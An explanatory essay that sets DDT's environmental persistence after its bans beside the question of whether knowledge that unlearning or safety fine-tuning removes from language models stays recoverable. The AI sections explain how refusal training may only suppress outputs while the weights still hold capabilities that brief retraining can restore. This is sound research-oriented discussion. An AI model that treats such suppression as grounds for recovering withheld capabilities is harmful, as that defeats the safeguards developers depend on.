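# DDT's persistence after the bans as a precedent for whether capabilities and data removed from AI models stay recoverable

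## What is being compared when a banned pesticide is set beside an AI model?

DDT (dichlorodiphenyltrichloroethane) is a synthetic insecticide. Farmers, foresters and health services sprayed it in large quantities from the 1940s onward, and most countries banned or restricted it starting in the 1970s. Decades later, it is still found in soil, lake and sea sediment, food and human body fat. Chemists class it as a persistent organic pollutant (POP), a carbon-based chemical that breaks down slowly, builds up in living things, travels far and causes harm.

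AI developers have a problem that looks similar. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is trained on a great deal of text, and some of it turns out to be unwelcome, such as a copyrighted novel, somebody's medical history, or instructions useful to a weapon-maker. Developers have techniques to make a finished model stop producing such material, but the material may still be in the model. DDT offers a long, well-measured record of how much can remain after a ban.

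### DDT and the bans

Chemists first made DDT in 1874. In 1939 the Swiss chemist Paul Müller and coworkers discovered that it killed insects, and within a few years the United States was producing it in bulk to fight typhus and malaria. After 1945 people used it on cotton, fruit trees, forests and houses. It was cheap, killed many kinds of insect, and lasted a long time. The US Environmental Protection Agency's survey *DDT Regulatory History* (1975) lists persistence among the reasons for DDT's early popularity and notes that it later became a reason for alarm.

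American use of DDT peaked in 1959 at nearly 80 million pounds, according to EPA's *DDT Ban Takes Effect* (1972). Production peaked in 1962 at 82 million kilograms, or about 180 million pounds, according to *Potential for Human Exposure*, a chapter of the US Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry's profile of the chemical. Exports probably explain most of the gap, since they grew from 12 percent of production in 1950 to 67 percent in 1969.

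In 1962 the biologist Rachel Carson published *Silent Spring*, which turned scattered scientific warnings into a public cause. Four government committees reported between 1963 and 1969, and all recommended phasing DDT out. In January 1971, after a lawsuit by the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaigning group, EPA gave notice that it would cancel the remaining registrations. Companies that sold DDT products asked for a hearing, which lasted seven months and included testimony from 125 expert witnesses. On June 14, 1972, EPA's administrator, William Ruckelshaus, ended nearly all remaining uses, effective December 31. He cited DDT's persistence, movement through the environment, build-up in food chains and toxic effects, and found that farmers had adequate substitutes.

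The order still allowed DDT for public health and quarantine uses, on a few minor crops, and for export. EPA could also make exceptions later. In 1974 it let the Forest Service spray DDT against a tussock moth outbreak in the Northwest, but in 1975 it refused Louisiana's request to use 2.25 million pounds on cotton.

All these decisions concerned permission. Ruckelshaus cancelled registrations, which are licences to sell a pesticide for a stated use. His order did not remove the 1.35 billion pounds of DDT that Americans had already applied over thirty years. Levels have fallen since, but ATSDR still describes DDT and its main breakdown products, DDE and DDD, as "virtually ubiquitous". The secretariat of the Stockholm Convention, the treaty that now governs such chemicals, reports DDT in food from all over the world and in breast milk.

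Governments adopted the Stockholm Convention in 2001, and it came into force in 2004. Annex A lists chemicals for elimination, Annex B lists chemicals for restriction, and Annex C covers pollutants that form unintentionally, often as by-products (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Can Global Chemicals Governance Help Phaseouts in Other Sectors?*, 2022). DDT is in Annex B. A country may still spray it against disease-carrying insects, in line with World Health Organization guidance, when it has no safe, effective and affordable local alternative. The country must join a public DDT Register and report on its DDT use every three years.

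Few countries still use the exemption. *DDT* (van den Berg, Amwele and colleagues, 2025) reports that only India, South Africa and Zimbabwe used DDT in 2023, and that the world total of 369 tonnes was 94 percent below the 2008 peak. Ethiopia, once a large user, banned DDT in 2010 but still has large obsolete stockpiles under guard, awaiting disposal.

Governments included DDT in the Stockholm Convention from the start. Chemicals proposed later have to meet all four screening criteria in the treaty's Annex D.

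| Property | What the proposing country must show |
|---|---|
| Persistence | A half-life above two months in water, or above six months in soil or in sediment; or other evidence that the chemical is persistent enough to matter |
| Bioaccumulation | A concentration factor above 5,000 in aquatic species or, without such data, a log Kow above 5; or other reasons for concern, such as high toxicity; or monitoring data from living things |
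| Long-range transport | Worrying levels far from any source; or monitoring data; or chemical properties and models that point to transport, with a half-life above two days for a chemical that travels mainly by air |
| Adverse effects | Evidence of harm to health or the environment, or toxicity data that indicate potential harm |

A half-life is the time it takes for half of a substance to disappear from soil, water or a body. The concentration factor is the level of a substance in an organism, such as a fish, divided by the level in the water around it. Log Kow measures how a chemical distributes between water and octanol, an oily alcohol used as a stand-in for fat. A value of 5 means the concentration is 100,000 times higher in the octanol than in the water.

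Persistence in this sense is a rate of loss, and the threshold is fairly low. A chemical with a soil half-life of just over six months qualifies, even though about three quarters of it is gone within a year. DDT's half-life in temperate soils is several times longer than the threshold. Under Annex D, field measurements can also suffice when a calculated value falls short. ATSDR estimates the half-life of DDT vapour in air at 37 hours, which is below the two-day threshold, yet DDT has been found in the Arctic and the Antarctic. The annex also calls for data on a chemical's transformation products where these are relevant. They are relevant for DDT because a survey that measured only DDT would record its conversion into DDE as a disappearance.

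### Weights, training and unlearning

Given some words, a language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, picks one, and repeats. The calculation uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are set during training and determine the model's behaviour. A novel that the model can recite exists in it only as an influence on the weights, mixed with the influence of everything else in the training text, so nobody can find the novel and delete it like a file.

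Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. An algorithm processes huge amounts of text, repeatedly adjusting the model's weights to make the actual next word slightly more probable. Most of a model's knowledge comes from this stage. The purpose is for the model to retain what it learns, much as durability was once part of DDT's appeal. Safety fine-tuning comes later and is far shorter. Developers collect requests that the model should decline, such as requests for help making a bomb, pair them with suitable refusals, and adjust the same weights until the model refuses such requests.

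Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data or skills. It exists because training a new model from scratch without the unwanted text is expensive. A developer usually prepares a forget set of examples showing what the model should lose and a retain set showing what it should keep. The retain set is included because, as *Erase or Hide?* (2025) notes, training against the forget set may otherwise wreck the model's remaining knowledge.

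Choosing the forget set is difficult. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, consider a person who wants a model to stop reproducing a song. That person cannot know which of the documents, quotations and near-copies in a training corpus of perhaps a trillion words or word fragments support the behaviour. When the researchers picked forget sets by matching words or exact strings, suppression was often weak. A forget set is a sample of the unwanted material, and the model may have learned the same thing from pages outside that sample.

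Unlearning methods target a model's outputs. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026) gives formulas for two of the mainstream approaches, where θ stands for the weights and p_θ(x) is the probability that the model gives to a passage x about the unwanted subject. Pretraining adjusts θ to raise log p_θ(x), and suppression-based unlearning adjusts θ to lower it. Refusal-based unlearning takes a question q about the subject and a refusal r, and minimises −log p_θ(r | q), which makes the refusal a likely reply to the question. Both formulas measure how likely the model is to produce particular text, and neither has a term for what the weights could still produce after some further change. The same paper says that unlearning aims to "eliminate or suppress" particular knowledge, and the comparison with DDT is about the difference between eliminating knowledge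 and suppressing it.

### Suppression and removal

Suppose a company discovers that its model gives expert lessons in picking locks, including step-by-step instructions for opening a common door lock with two pieces of wire. The company gathers a few hundred pages on lock-picking as a forget set and runs an unlearning method on the model. The model now answers that it has no information on the subject. After it gives that answer to several thousand test questions, the company announces that the capability is gone.

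The training may have left the weights that produced the lock-picking lessons much as they were, and made a small adjustment elsewhere so that the model apologises instead of answering questions about locks. Undoing the adjustment would bring the lessons back. This is suppression, in which the behaviour is gone from ordinary outputs but the weights still hold what produced it. Or the training may have changed those weights so thoroughly that anyone who wanted the lessons back would have to teach the model the subject from the beginning. This is removal, which is meant here more strictly than in everyday use. It means that the weights give no more help in regaining the capability than those of a model that never had it. The company cannot tell from its several thousand test questions which of the two it has achieved. To find out, it would have to try teaching the model lock-picking again and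 see how quickly the skill came back.

The model that never had the capability is called an oracle model. Researchers train it in the same way as the original, but on D∖F, which is all the training data (D) except the material to be forgotten (F, the forget set). *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", holds that the only proper test of an unlearned model is how closely it resembles the oracle model.

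A model that meets this standard may still be able to infer some of what was removed. A model that had never processed a page on lock-picking would still have processed plenty about springs, pins and keys, and it might make a fair guess at how a lock opens. *Position* makes the general point that a retrained model can still give some probability to the forgotten outputs if the rest of the data supports them. A model that shuts down at every mention of a lock therefore does not resemble the retrained model, and its silence is better evidence that somebody trained it to be silent than that the knowledge has gone. On these grounds, the paper does not count output suppression, refusal training or methods that overwrite one answer with another as "unlearning". Most of the field uses the word more loosely, which has the merit of leaving open what a given method achieves.

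There are degrees between the two outcomes. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, proposes three levels of unlearning and ties each to the kind of opponent it would withstand. At the lowest level, the model no longer produces the material under standard prompting, which is enough against a person who can only type ordinary questions. At the middle level, the knowledge is weaker but not entirely gone. The highest level is true forgetting, which would hold even against someone who has the model's weights. The survey puts most gradient-based methods, which adjust the weights in the same way as pretraining, at the lowest level and calls true forgetting an open challenge.

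*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why the absence of a sensitive fact from a model's output is weak evidence that the model has lost it. The paper divides a model into a backbone, which turns a question into an internal representation, and a decoder, which turns that representation into words. It derives an upper bound on how much information about a sensitive fact S an observer can get from the output, and a decoder that is insensitive to S makes this bound very small. It also derives a lower bound on the information about S in the internal representation, which depends only on the backbone and stays above zero whatever happens to the decoder. A model's output can therefore reveal almost nothing about S while its internal representation still contains information about it. Only experiments can show how far a particular unlearning method changes the backbone.

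Set beside DDT, the question comes to this. A ban ends use, not presence. Does unlearning or safety fine-tuning end presence, or only use?

For a model, "use" means what it produces in ordinary operation. "Presence" means that its weights give anyone trying to recover a capability a head start over someone starting with an oracle model, one never trained on the removed material. Safety fine-tuning resembles the 1972 order because it aims to stop certain outputs, and its developers need not claim more than that. Ruckelshaus never suggested that cancelling registrations would clean up fields, so finding DDT in a lake bed today doesn't show that the order failed. Developers of unlearning methods claim to remove the material itself, so their claim is undermined if an afternoon's retraining brings back a novel the model was supposed to have unlearned.

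### Asbestos, PFAS and plastics

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, compared AI to asbestos, another persistent substance, at Harvard Medical School's Precision Medicine conference in 2019. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Will artificial intelligence replace doctors?* (2019), Zittrain said that AI turns up all over the place although nobody explicitly installed it, and that people may come to regret its latent effects when "it's already too hard to get it all out". Zittrain returned to the comparison in the Harvard Gazette, in a passage quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2020), to warn that AI in health care could do widespread harm that is not immediately apparent. Zittrain was talking about removing software from institutions, which is a different problem from unlearning, the removal of knowledge from software.

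Miranda Bogen's *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* compares AI systems to PFAS, industrial compounds used in raincoats and food packaging. Toxicologists at the manufacturer DuPont saw signs of harm in rats around 1961, but the company kept the evidence to itself, and public research established the harm only after the chemicals had spread everywhere. Bogen expects some harms from AI to build up in the same way, in small doses. For example, hiring software that ranks certain candidates a little lower every time does damage that can't be seen in any single decision. The essay draws its lessons from how American agencies learned to regulate chemicals and radiation, above all from their practice of separating the scientific estimate of a risk from the political decision about how much of it to accept.

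*AI is the New Plastics. Can We Govern it Better?*, published by the online law and security policy forum Just Security, compares AI to plastic because of its ubiquity. AI is spreading through search engines, phones, toys and toothbrushes as plastic once spread through packaging. The essay recommends European-style rules graded by risk, along with public education, before AI becomes too embedded in daily life to remove.

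In these three comparisons, AI is the pollutant and society is the soil. In the DDT comparison, the model is the soil and the pollutant is a skill or text inside it. Evidence for one kind of comparison therefore doesn't support the other. A hospital might be unable to give up AI software even after the developer had completely removed a stolen textbook from it, and software that nobody uses any more might still contain the whole book. Any claim that weights retain what developers try to remove has to be based on tests of the weights.

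Bogen comes closest to that subject in a list of ways the chemical analogy is imperfect, one of which is that minor tweaks to a model can meaningfully change how safe it is. This complicates regulation, because the model that passed inspection may differ from the one in use. It also matters for unlearning. If a minor tweak brings back a skill that took a long pretraining run to build, most of the skill was probably still in the model.

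## Why is DDT still in soil, water and body fat?

DDT lasts for decades, even though sunlight, microbes and evaporation begin to break it down or carry it away as soon as it is sprayed. A language model's weights, by contrast, stay the same until somebody changes them.

DDT can be destroyed. ATSDR reports that an incinerator running at about 880 to 1,260 °C destroys more than 99.99 percent of the DDT fed into it in roughly a second. In laboratory experiments, a white-rot fungus, which digests wood, has broken the molecule down completely. DDT lasts outdoors mainly because it collects in places where little can break it down, and because its usual breakdown products, DDE and DDD, also last.

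### Water and soil

A DDT molecule has two rings of carbon atoms and five chlorine atoms, which make it strongly water-repellent, according to *Lessons learned from two applied approaches for treatment of aged DDT-contaminated soil*. A litre of water dissolves at most 0.025 milligrams of DDT, so dissolving one gram would take at least 40,000 litres. ATSDR gives DDT a log Kow of 6.91, which means its concentration is about eight million times higher in octanol than in water.

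Organic matter in soil, the decayed remains of plants and animals, acts rather like octanol. Chemists measure how strongly a chemical binds to it with a ratio called Koc, which is the chemical's concentration in the soil's organic carbon divided by its concentration in the surrounding water. For DDT, Koc is about 150,000, so rain carries very little of it downwards. Even at sites with 29 to 959 milligrams of DDT per kilogram of surface soil, levels in groundwater were close to the limit of detection. Most of the DDT that runs off a field travels on soil particles and settles with them as sediment in rivers and lakes.

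Aircraft sprayed forests in Maine with DDT between 1958 and 1967. Dimond and Owen (1996) reported in *Long-term residue of DDT compounds in forest soils in Maine* that the residue was still in the organic mat on the forest floor in 1993, with little sign that it had moved into the mineral soil underneath.

Binding also keeps DDT away from the microbes that could break it down. Most biodegradation in soil takes place in water, according to *Modeling the Soil Dissipation Kinetics of Small Molecules* (Scholz, Marchese Robinson and colleagues, 2026), and hardly any of the DDT is in the water. Over the years, some of it also moves into tiny pores in the soil particles, where microbes can't reach it. The microbes that do break down DDT gain little from it. They live on other food and degrade DDT incidentally, which microbiologists call co-metabolism, so there is no reason to expect their population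 to grow in a heavily sprayed field.

### DDE and DDD

In well-aired soil, microbes mostly turn DDT into DDE by removing one hydrogen atom and one chlorine atom. In flooded soil or airless lake mud, they mostly make DDD by swapping one chlorine atom for a hydrogen atom. Both products keep DDT's two rings and four of its five chlorines, and behave much like DDT. They dissolve slightly better in water, at 0.12 milligrams per litre for DDE and 0.09 for DDD, but their log Kow values are 6.51 and 6.02, so they collect in the same organic matter and fat.

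Sunlight also speeds up the conversion of DDT to DDE. In a 90-day experiment that ATSDR describes, 65 percent of the DDT remained in soil exposed to light, against 91 percent in soil kept dark. In another experiment, ten hours of ultraviolet light completely broke down less than 0.1 percent of the DDT. Ten hours is a short test, but the result fits the general pattern that DDT changes into other compounds much more readily than it breaks down completely.

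DDE is the most persistent of the three. It often resists breakdown by microbes, with or without oxygen, and its half-life in temperate soils is more than 20 years. In surface water across the United States, sunlight would break down half the DDE in about a day in summer and about six days in winter, but no sunlight reaches DDE in the mud at the bottom of a lake. DDD seems to disappear faster in some places. In one pasture, researchers found so little of it that it must have been disappearing at least as fast as it formed.

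The conversion has gone much further in some soils than in others. In the Maine forests, DDE and DDD each made up about a third of the residue by 1993. *Impact of organic contaminants in soils from Important Bird and Biodiversity areas*, a survey of Spanish sites, reports DDE in 76 percent of soil samples and DDT in only 24 percent, mostly at low levels. Workers at Kolleberga, a former tree nursery in southern Sweden, used to dip young trees in barrels of DDT. Decades after the Swedish ban, the insecticide's main active ingredient still makes up about 77 percent of the residue there, according to *Development of simplified probabilistic models for predicting phytoextraction timeframes of soil contaminants*. That is close to the make-up of the commercial product, so very little can have broken down.

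### Half-lives in soil

The half-lives that ATSDR has collected for DDT in soil differ by a factor of about 500.

| Where | Half-life |
|---|---|
| Tropical and subtropical soils in 13 countries | 22 to 327 days |
| A very acidic soil in Brazil | More than 672 days |
| Temperate soils | 837 to 6,087 days (2.3 to 16.7 years) |
| Sprayed forest soils in Maine | 20 to 30 years |

A more detailed passage in the same profile puts the top of the tropical range at 365 days, from a site in China.

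The tropical figures come from field experiments run under the International Atomic Energy Agency in the 1980s and early 1990s. Researchers applied DDT labelled with radioactive carbon to track what happened to it. After a year, the soil at tropical sites held between 5 percent (in Tanzania) and 15 percent (in Indonesia) of the dose. Tropical soils lose DDT faster than temperate soils, probably mainly because heat makes it evaporate faster.

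DDT that evaporates from soil still exists. It drifts, comes down with rain or dust, and evaporates again, gradually moving from warm regions towards the poles. Researchers who treated a pond with DDT could not detect any in the water 30 to 40 days later. The sediment, algae, invertebrates and fish accounted for only 10 percent of it, and the researchers presumed that the rest had gone into the air. A half-life in soil or water therefore measures how fast a chemical disappears from that soil or water, both by breaking down and by moving elsewhere.

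How long DDT lasts also depends heavily on local conditions. Over 19 years in British Columbia, dark, peaty "muck" soils lost 70 percent of their DDT, while loamy sands lost nearly all of it. In the pasture study, irrigated soil held about 40 percent as much residue as unirrigated soil. Deep ploughing slows the loss, possibly because buried DDT cannot easily evaporate.

### Why one half-life misleads

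A half-life is constant only if every molecule has the same chance of disappearing in any given year. In that case the amount left after t years is

A = A₀e^(−kt)

where A₀ is the starting amount and k is the rate of loss. The half-life is then ln 2 / k, however much or little remains. Many chemicals in soil do not follow this rule, as Scholz and colleagues explain. Part of the chemical is easily available and goes quickly, and the rest is protected and lingers. One common way to describe this is with two pools, each with its own rate:

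A = A₀[g e^(−k₁t) + (1 − g)e^(−k₂t)]

Here g is the share of the chemical that starts in the fast pool.

Suppose that 80 percent of the DDT in a field has a half-life of 2 years and the other 20 percent has a half-life of 30 years. After two years, the fast pool is down to 40 percent of the original total and the slow pool to 19 percent, which leaves 59 percent. A chemist who had only these two years of measurements and assumed a single rate would calculate a half-life of 2.6 years, and would therefore underestimate how much DDT remains in later years.

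| Years after spraying | Actually left (two pools) | Predicted from the first two years (one rate) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59% | 59% |
| 5 | 32% | 27% |
| 10 | 18% | 7% |
| 20 | 13% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 6.3% | 0.0002% |

By year 50 the fast pool has halved 25 times and is practically gone. The slow pool has halved less than twice, leaving 0.2 × 2^(−50/30) = 0.063, or about 6 percent of the original DDT. The single-rate prediction is too low by a factor of more than 30,000. But at five years the gap is only 5 percentage points, which could easily go unnoticed in patchy soil.

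In this field, DDT takes 2.7 years to halve the first time, 4 years the second, nearly 14 the third, and about 30 each time after that. The correct half-life for the same DDT in the same soil therefore depends on when it is measured.

The numbers in the example are invented, but the loss of DDT from soil does slow over time. According to ATSDR, much of the early loss is evaporation, while biodegradation matters more later and slows as the remaining DDT becomes harder for microbes to reach. Tests of new pesticides tend to cover only the early, fast phase. The soil data that Scholz and colleagues used, from the pesticide maker Syngenta, stop at 122 days. Critics had complained that pesticides last longer than their authorisation documents predict. *The European regulatory system for plant protection products*, a response to those critics, acknowledges that extrapolating from the fast phase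 underestimates how much stays in the soil.

In some fields, the residue declines at a constant rate. Beyer and Gale (2013), in *Persistence and changes in bioavailability of dieldrin, DDE and heptachlor epoxide*, studied earthworms from experimental plots that had received one moderate application of pesticide 45 years earlier. The half-life of DDE in the worms was 5.3 years, not significantly different from the estimate made after 20 years. At that rate, about 0.3 percent of the starting level would remain after 45 years, and the worms still contained 52 nanograms of DDE per gram. In Maine, by contrast, Dimond and Owen found evidence of decline only in the third decade, so measurements from the first ten years would have suggested that the DDT was hardly disappearing.

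Long forecasts of DDT's persistence may therefore be too high or too low. Point Pelee National Park in Ontario has hot spots with more than 130,000 nanograms of DDT per gram of soil, left from mosquito and pest control between the 1940s and the 1960s. Clow, Rutter and Zeeb (2016), in *Residual dichlorodiphenyltrichloroethane distribution in the soils and sediments*, calculated half-lives of 27 to 40 years there and concluded that the worst spots could stay above federal guidelines for another 220 to 342 years. That is about eight more halvings, and fewer than two have happened so far.

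### Fat, food chains and people

DDT collects in animal fat for the same reason it collects in soil organic matter. People take it in mostly through meat, fish and dairy products. According to the chapter on the body in ATSDR's *DDT, DDE, and DDD*, it passes from the gut into the lymph and blood and settles in each tissue roughly in proportion to the tissue's fat content. In volunteers who swallowed DDT, the concentration in body fat was about 280 times that in blood.

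The body gets rid of DDT by slowly converting it into compounds that can leave in urine, mainly an acid called DDA. Volunteers who took 35 milligrams of DDT a day for up to 18 months excreted only 13 to 16 percent of the daily dose as DDA. DDE stays in the body longest, followed by DDT and then DDD. Nursing mothers also lose DDE through their milk, which passes it to the baby. In 40 Chinese mothers, DDE in milk fat fell from 307 to 196 nanograms per gram over six months of breastfeeding.

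Measuring how long people keep these chemicals is hard because health surveys usually test different people each time. Ritter, Scheringer and colleagues (2009), in *A Multi-Individual Pharmacokinetic Model Framework for Interpreting Time Trends of Persistent Chemicals*, worked out mathematically what such surveys measure after a ban. If the DDT in food halves every ten years, 30-year-olds tested ten years after an earlier group of 30-year-olds have eaten half as much at every age, so they carry half as much, however quickly or slowly human bodies eliminate it. The decline between surveys therefore shows how fast DDT in food is falling. The speed of elimination affects only how high the levels are to begin with.

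Ritter and colleagues used those levels to estimate how quickly people eliminate DDT and DDE. They took the decline in intake from Swedish surveys of people who had lived mostly after the ban, and the amount of DDT that Swedes were eating from two studies of food on sale. That left the elimination rate as the only unknown, and they calculated a half-life of 6.2 years for DDE and 2.2 years for DDT. British data gave 7.6 and 2.1 years. An earlier study that tested the same individuals repeatedly had found a median of 8.6 years for DDE, though people in such studies usually go on eating small amounts, which can make elimination look slower than it is. *Association between Lung Function in Adults and Plasma DDT and DDE Levels* cites longer half-lives, 6 years for DDT and up to 10 for DDE. The estimates for DDT differ widely, but DDE lasts longer in every source that gives both figures. With a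 half-life of 7 years, a person who took in no more DDE would still have an eighth of the original amount after 21 years.

DDT becomes more concentrated up a food chain because an animal eats many times its own weight, burns most of the food for energy, and keeps much of the DDT. In an estuary on Long Island, researchers found 0.04 milligrams of DDT per kilogram in plankton, 0.3 in invertebrates, 4.1 in fish and 24 in fish-eating birds, 600 times the concentration in plankton.

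Some of an increase like that could be because the animals higher up are fatter. Kesic, Elliott and colleagues (2021), in *Continuing Persistence and Biomagnification of DDT and Metabolites*, allowed for this by expressing every concentration per gram of fat or its equivalent. They sampled ten fruit orchards in the Okanagan valley of British Columbia in 2019. DDE averaged 16.1 micrograms per gram in soil, 96.5 in earthworms and 568 in the eggs of American robins, which feed on the worms. It rose about sixfold at each step, whereas the three figures would be about the same if DDE had only spread evenly among fats. The levels were similar to those from the 1990s. Some orchards had more DDT than DDE in their soil, which may mean that somebody used DDT there more recently than in the others.

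### Trout in New Brunswick

Between 1952 and 1968, aircraft sprayed about 5.7 million kilograms of DDT on the forests of New Brunswick, in eastern Canada, to fight the spruce budworm, a moth whose caterpillars eat conifer needles. In *Legacy DDT and its metabolites in Brook Trout from lakes*, Kurek, Fraser and colleagues (2025) measured DDT and its breakdown products, DDE and DDD, in five small lakes whose watersheds had been under the flight paths and in two reference lakes in the south of the province, outside the sprayed area. They tested the top one to three centimetres of sediment and the flesh of 42 brook trout, most of them caught by angling in 2020.

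| Lake | DDT sprayed on watershed (kg per hectare) | DDT, DDE and DDD in recent sediment (ng/g, dry) | DDT, DDE and DDD in trout (ng/g, wet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthony (reference) | 0 | 15.5 | 7 |
| Bennett (reference) | 0 | 17.3 | 6 |
| Goodwin | 0.5 | 40.3 | 15 |
| Sinclair | 1.1 | 146.5 | 162 |
| California | 2.2 | 185.0 | 179 |
| Upsalquitch | 3.1 | 123.0 | 148 |
| Middle Peaked Mountain | 3.2 | 236.9 | 102 |

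Canada's guideline for protecting birds and mammals that eat fish is 14 nanograms per gram. Average levels in trout were above it in all five sprayed lakes and below it in the reference lakes. Kurek and colleagues put the overall level in the sprayed lakes at about ten times the guideline, although the five lake averages in the table come out closer to nine. The figure for Bennett Lake is an assumed value, because none of its fish had measurable amounts of any of the compounds and the researchers counted each undetected compound as half the detection limit.

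Most of what remained was DDE and DDD, which form as DDT breaks down. In the sediment of the sprayed lakes, DDE made up about 56 percent of the total and DDD about 35 percent. In the trout, DDE alone made up about 76 percent, and 14 of the 29 fish from sprayed lakes had no measurable DDT.

Size might explain a little of the difference, but not much, between the reference trout and the others. The reference trout were smaller than most of the others, and bigger trout tended to contain more of the pollutants. But trout from Upsalquitch contained about 20 times as much as those from Anthony, though they averaged 180 grams to Anthony's 162 and were slightly leaner. Diet doesn't seem to explain the difference either. Kurek and colleagues compared forms of nitrogen and carbon in the trout and their prey, which show roughly how high in the food chain an animal feeds, and found the trout at similar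 levels in all seven lakes. They concluded that the trout are picking up old DDT stored in the lake sediment.

The amount of DDT sprayed around a lake only roughly predicts the amount in its fish. Middle Peaked Mountain Lake had the most DDT sprayed around it and the most in its sediment, but its trout had only the fourth-highest DDT level. The study included five sprayed lakes, too few to explain why. About 500 of the province's roughly 2,500 lakes lie in sprayed watersheds, so researchers could test many more.

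### Gull eggs on the Baltic

A recent study of birds found DDE just as widespread. For *Still exposed?* (2026), Wlodarz, Habedank and Schmitz Ornés collected 60 black-headed gull eggs from two colonies on the German Baltic coast in 2023 and 2024. All 60 contained DDE, at an average of 0.57 milligrams per kilogram. An earlier study reported an average of 0.59 in eggs sampled from the region in 1986. Over the same period, PCBs, a group of banned industrial chemicals, fell from more than 2 milligrams per kilogram to 0.18.

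Wider surveys of the Baltic have found large declines in DDT and its breakdown products, including DDE, since the 1980s. The earlier study may have used different methods and its original data are lost, so its results may not be comparable with the newer ones. The gulls' eggs showed no sign of the shell thinning that made DDT notorious. But 33 of the 60 eggs contained some unconverted DDT as well as DDE. Wlodarz and colleagues think most of the contamination is old, and that some of this DDT may have come back into the food chain from sediment, though they could not rule out a fresh source.

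## How do chemists tell a destroyed pollutant from one that is locked away?

To measure DDT in soil, a chemist washes it out with a solvent and then analyses the solvent. A result of "not detected" means the solvent brought out too little DDT for the instrument to register, and a stronger solvent might have brought out more.

Schäffer, Kästner and Trapp (2018), in *A unified approach for including non-extractable residues (NER) of chemicals and pesticides*, recommend extracting a chemical from soil in stages. The chemist starts with a weak salt solution, similar to the water in soil pores, which removes roughly the portion that soil organisms can absorb directly. The chemist then shakes the soil for 4 to 24 hours with mixtures of water and organic solvent, and finally applies solvents under harsher conditions, such as high temperature and pressure. The order matters because a pure solvent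 draws water out of clay, which then shrinks and can trap molecules between its layers. Whatever remains of the chemical in the soil is the bound residue.

The size of the bound residue therefore depends on the procedure. Chemists have reported anywhere from 4 to 48 percent of the pesticide propiconazole as bound, and 6 to 65 percent of the pesticide propoxycarbazone. *Cationic polyacrylamide copolymers (PAMs)*, a study of a polymer that makes sewage sludge clump together, gives a clearer example. Just after the researchers mixed treated sludge into soil, a zinc chloride solution left about 75 percent of the polymer unextracted, while sodium hydroxide left only 8 percent. The polymer had had no time to change, so the difference came from the extraction.

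A harsher extraction isn't always better, because sodium hydroxide also dissolves part of the soil's organic matter and may release material that rain and microbes would never reach. Schäffer and colleagues therefore advise against using strong acids and alkalis at this stage. *Scientific concepts and methods for moving persistence assessments into the 21st century* calls the definition of bound residue "operational", meaning that it depends on how chemists treat the soil.

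### Ageing and bound residues

DDT becomes harder to extract as it moves into organic matter and tiny soil pores, a process soil chemists call ageing. According to Schäffer and colleagues, chemicals with a log Kow above about 6, such as DDT, are especially prone to it. Even an easily digestible substance can last a long time once it is inside the organic matter or pores, as proteins do when they stick to a solid.

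Ageing protects DDT from microbes but also makes it less available to worms and plants. A gram of aged DDT is therefore likely to last longer than a fresh gram and do less harm in any one year. A measurement of total DDT does not show how much is available. Casey (2026), in *DDT in aged, contaminated soils from Swedish forest nurseries*, measured the available part separately by shaking soil and water with plastic strips for 28 days. The strips absorb DDT from the water in a known proportion, so the amount in the plastic shows how much was dissolved.

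Scientists and regulators disagree about whether bound residue still counts as pollution. European pesticide rules have tended to treat it as degraded and harmless, at least below certain thresholds. The rules for general industrial chemicals treat it as the intact original chemical, potentially available, unless there is clear evidence otherwise. Schäffer and colleagues call the two views "safe sink" and "hidden hazard".

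Bound residue usually comes out slowly, and soil microbes may then break it down. But many studies have found that plant roots and the guts of soil animals can release it, and ATSDR reports that earthworms help turn soil-bound DDT into forms that living things can absorb. *Formation and Fate of Point-Source Nonextractable DDT-Related Compounds* (Zhu, Dsikowitzky and colleagues, 2019) studies bound DDT residues in contaminated soil and sediment and argues that risk assessments should not neglect them.

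Part of the disagreement arises because "bound residue" covers three different things.

| Class | What has happened to the pollutant | How chemists identify it | Can it come back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trapped | It sticks to surfaces or sits inside pores, chemically unchanged or partly broken down | It comes out when a reagent loosens the organic matter | Yes, sometimes easily |
| Chemically bonded | It, or a breakdown product, has formed strong bonds with organic matter | It stays in the soil after that treatment | Unlikely |
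| Built into living matter | Microbes have digested it and used its atoms to build their own cells | Its atoms turn up in amino acids, the building blocks of protein | No, because the pollutant no longer exists |

The loosening reagent replaces certain hydrogen atoms in the organic matter with groups containing silicon. The clumps then lose the weak bonds that hold them together and partly fall apart, which frees whatever was inside. Laboratories have not yet standardised this treatment, and the results can overlap. For example, some carbon that microbes have built into their cells may come out with the trapped pollutant.

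DDT probably ends up mostly in the trapped class, because Schäffer and colleagues expect chemicals with such a high log Kow to go there. Chemists have also found DDT breakdown products chemically bound to organic matter by ester bonds, which water can split under the right conditions.

Schäffer and colleagues propose treating any unidentified bound residue as pollutant that could return. Anyone who wants to call it safe would have to show that microbes have digested it, that it is chemically bonded, or that hardly any of it comes out. For the last test, they suggest a limit of about 2 percent a year, which is roughly how fast a living soil breaks down its own organic matter. This is a sensible default, though at that rate half the residue would be out in 34 years.

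### Following the carbon

The most thorough way to trace what happens to a chemical such as DDT is to make it with radioactive carbon-14. Carbon-14 behaves chemically almost exactly like ordinary carbon, but instruments can detect it in any compound.

1. Chemists make DDT with carbon-14 in its rings, the part of the molecule least likely to break off. If they labelled a part that came off easily, the label could disappear while most of the molecule remained.
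2. They mix a known amount into soil in a closed container, and pass the outgoing air through traps that collect carbon dioxide and evaporated DDT separately.
3. After weeks or months they extract the soil in stages, measure the radioactivity in each extract, and separate out DDT, DDE, DDD and other products.
4. They burn the extracted soil and measure the carbon-14 in the gas it gives off. This is the bound residue.
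5. They add everything up:

label applied = carbon dioxide + evaporated chemicals + extractable chemicals + bound residue

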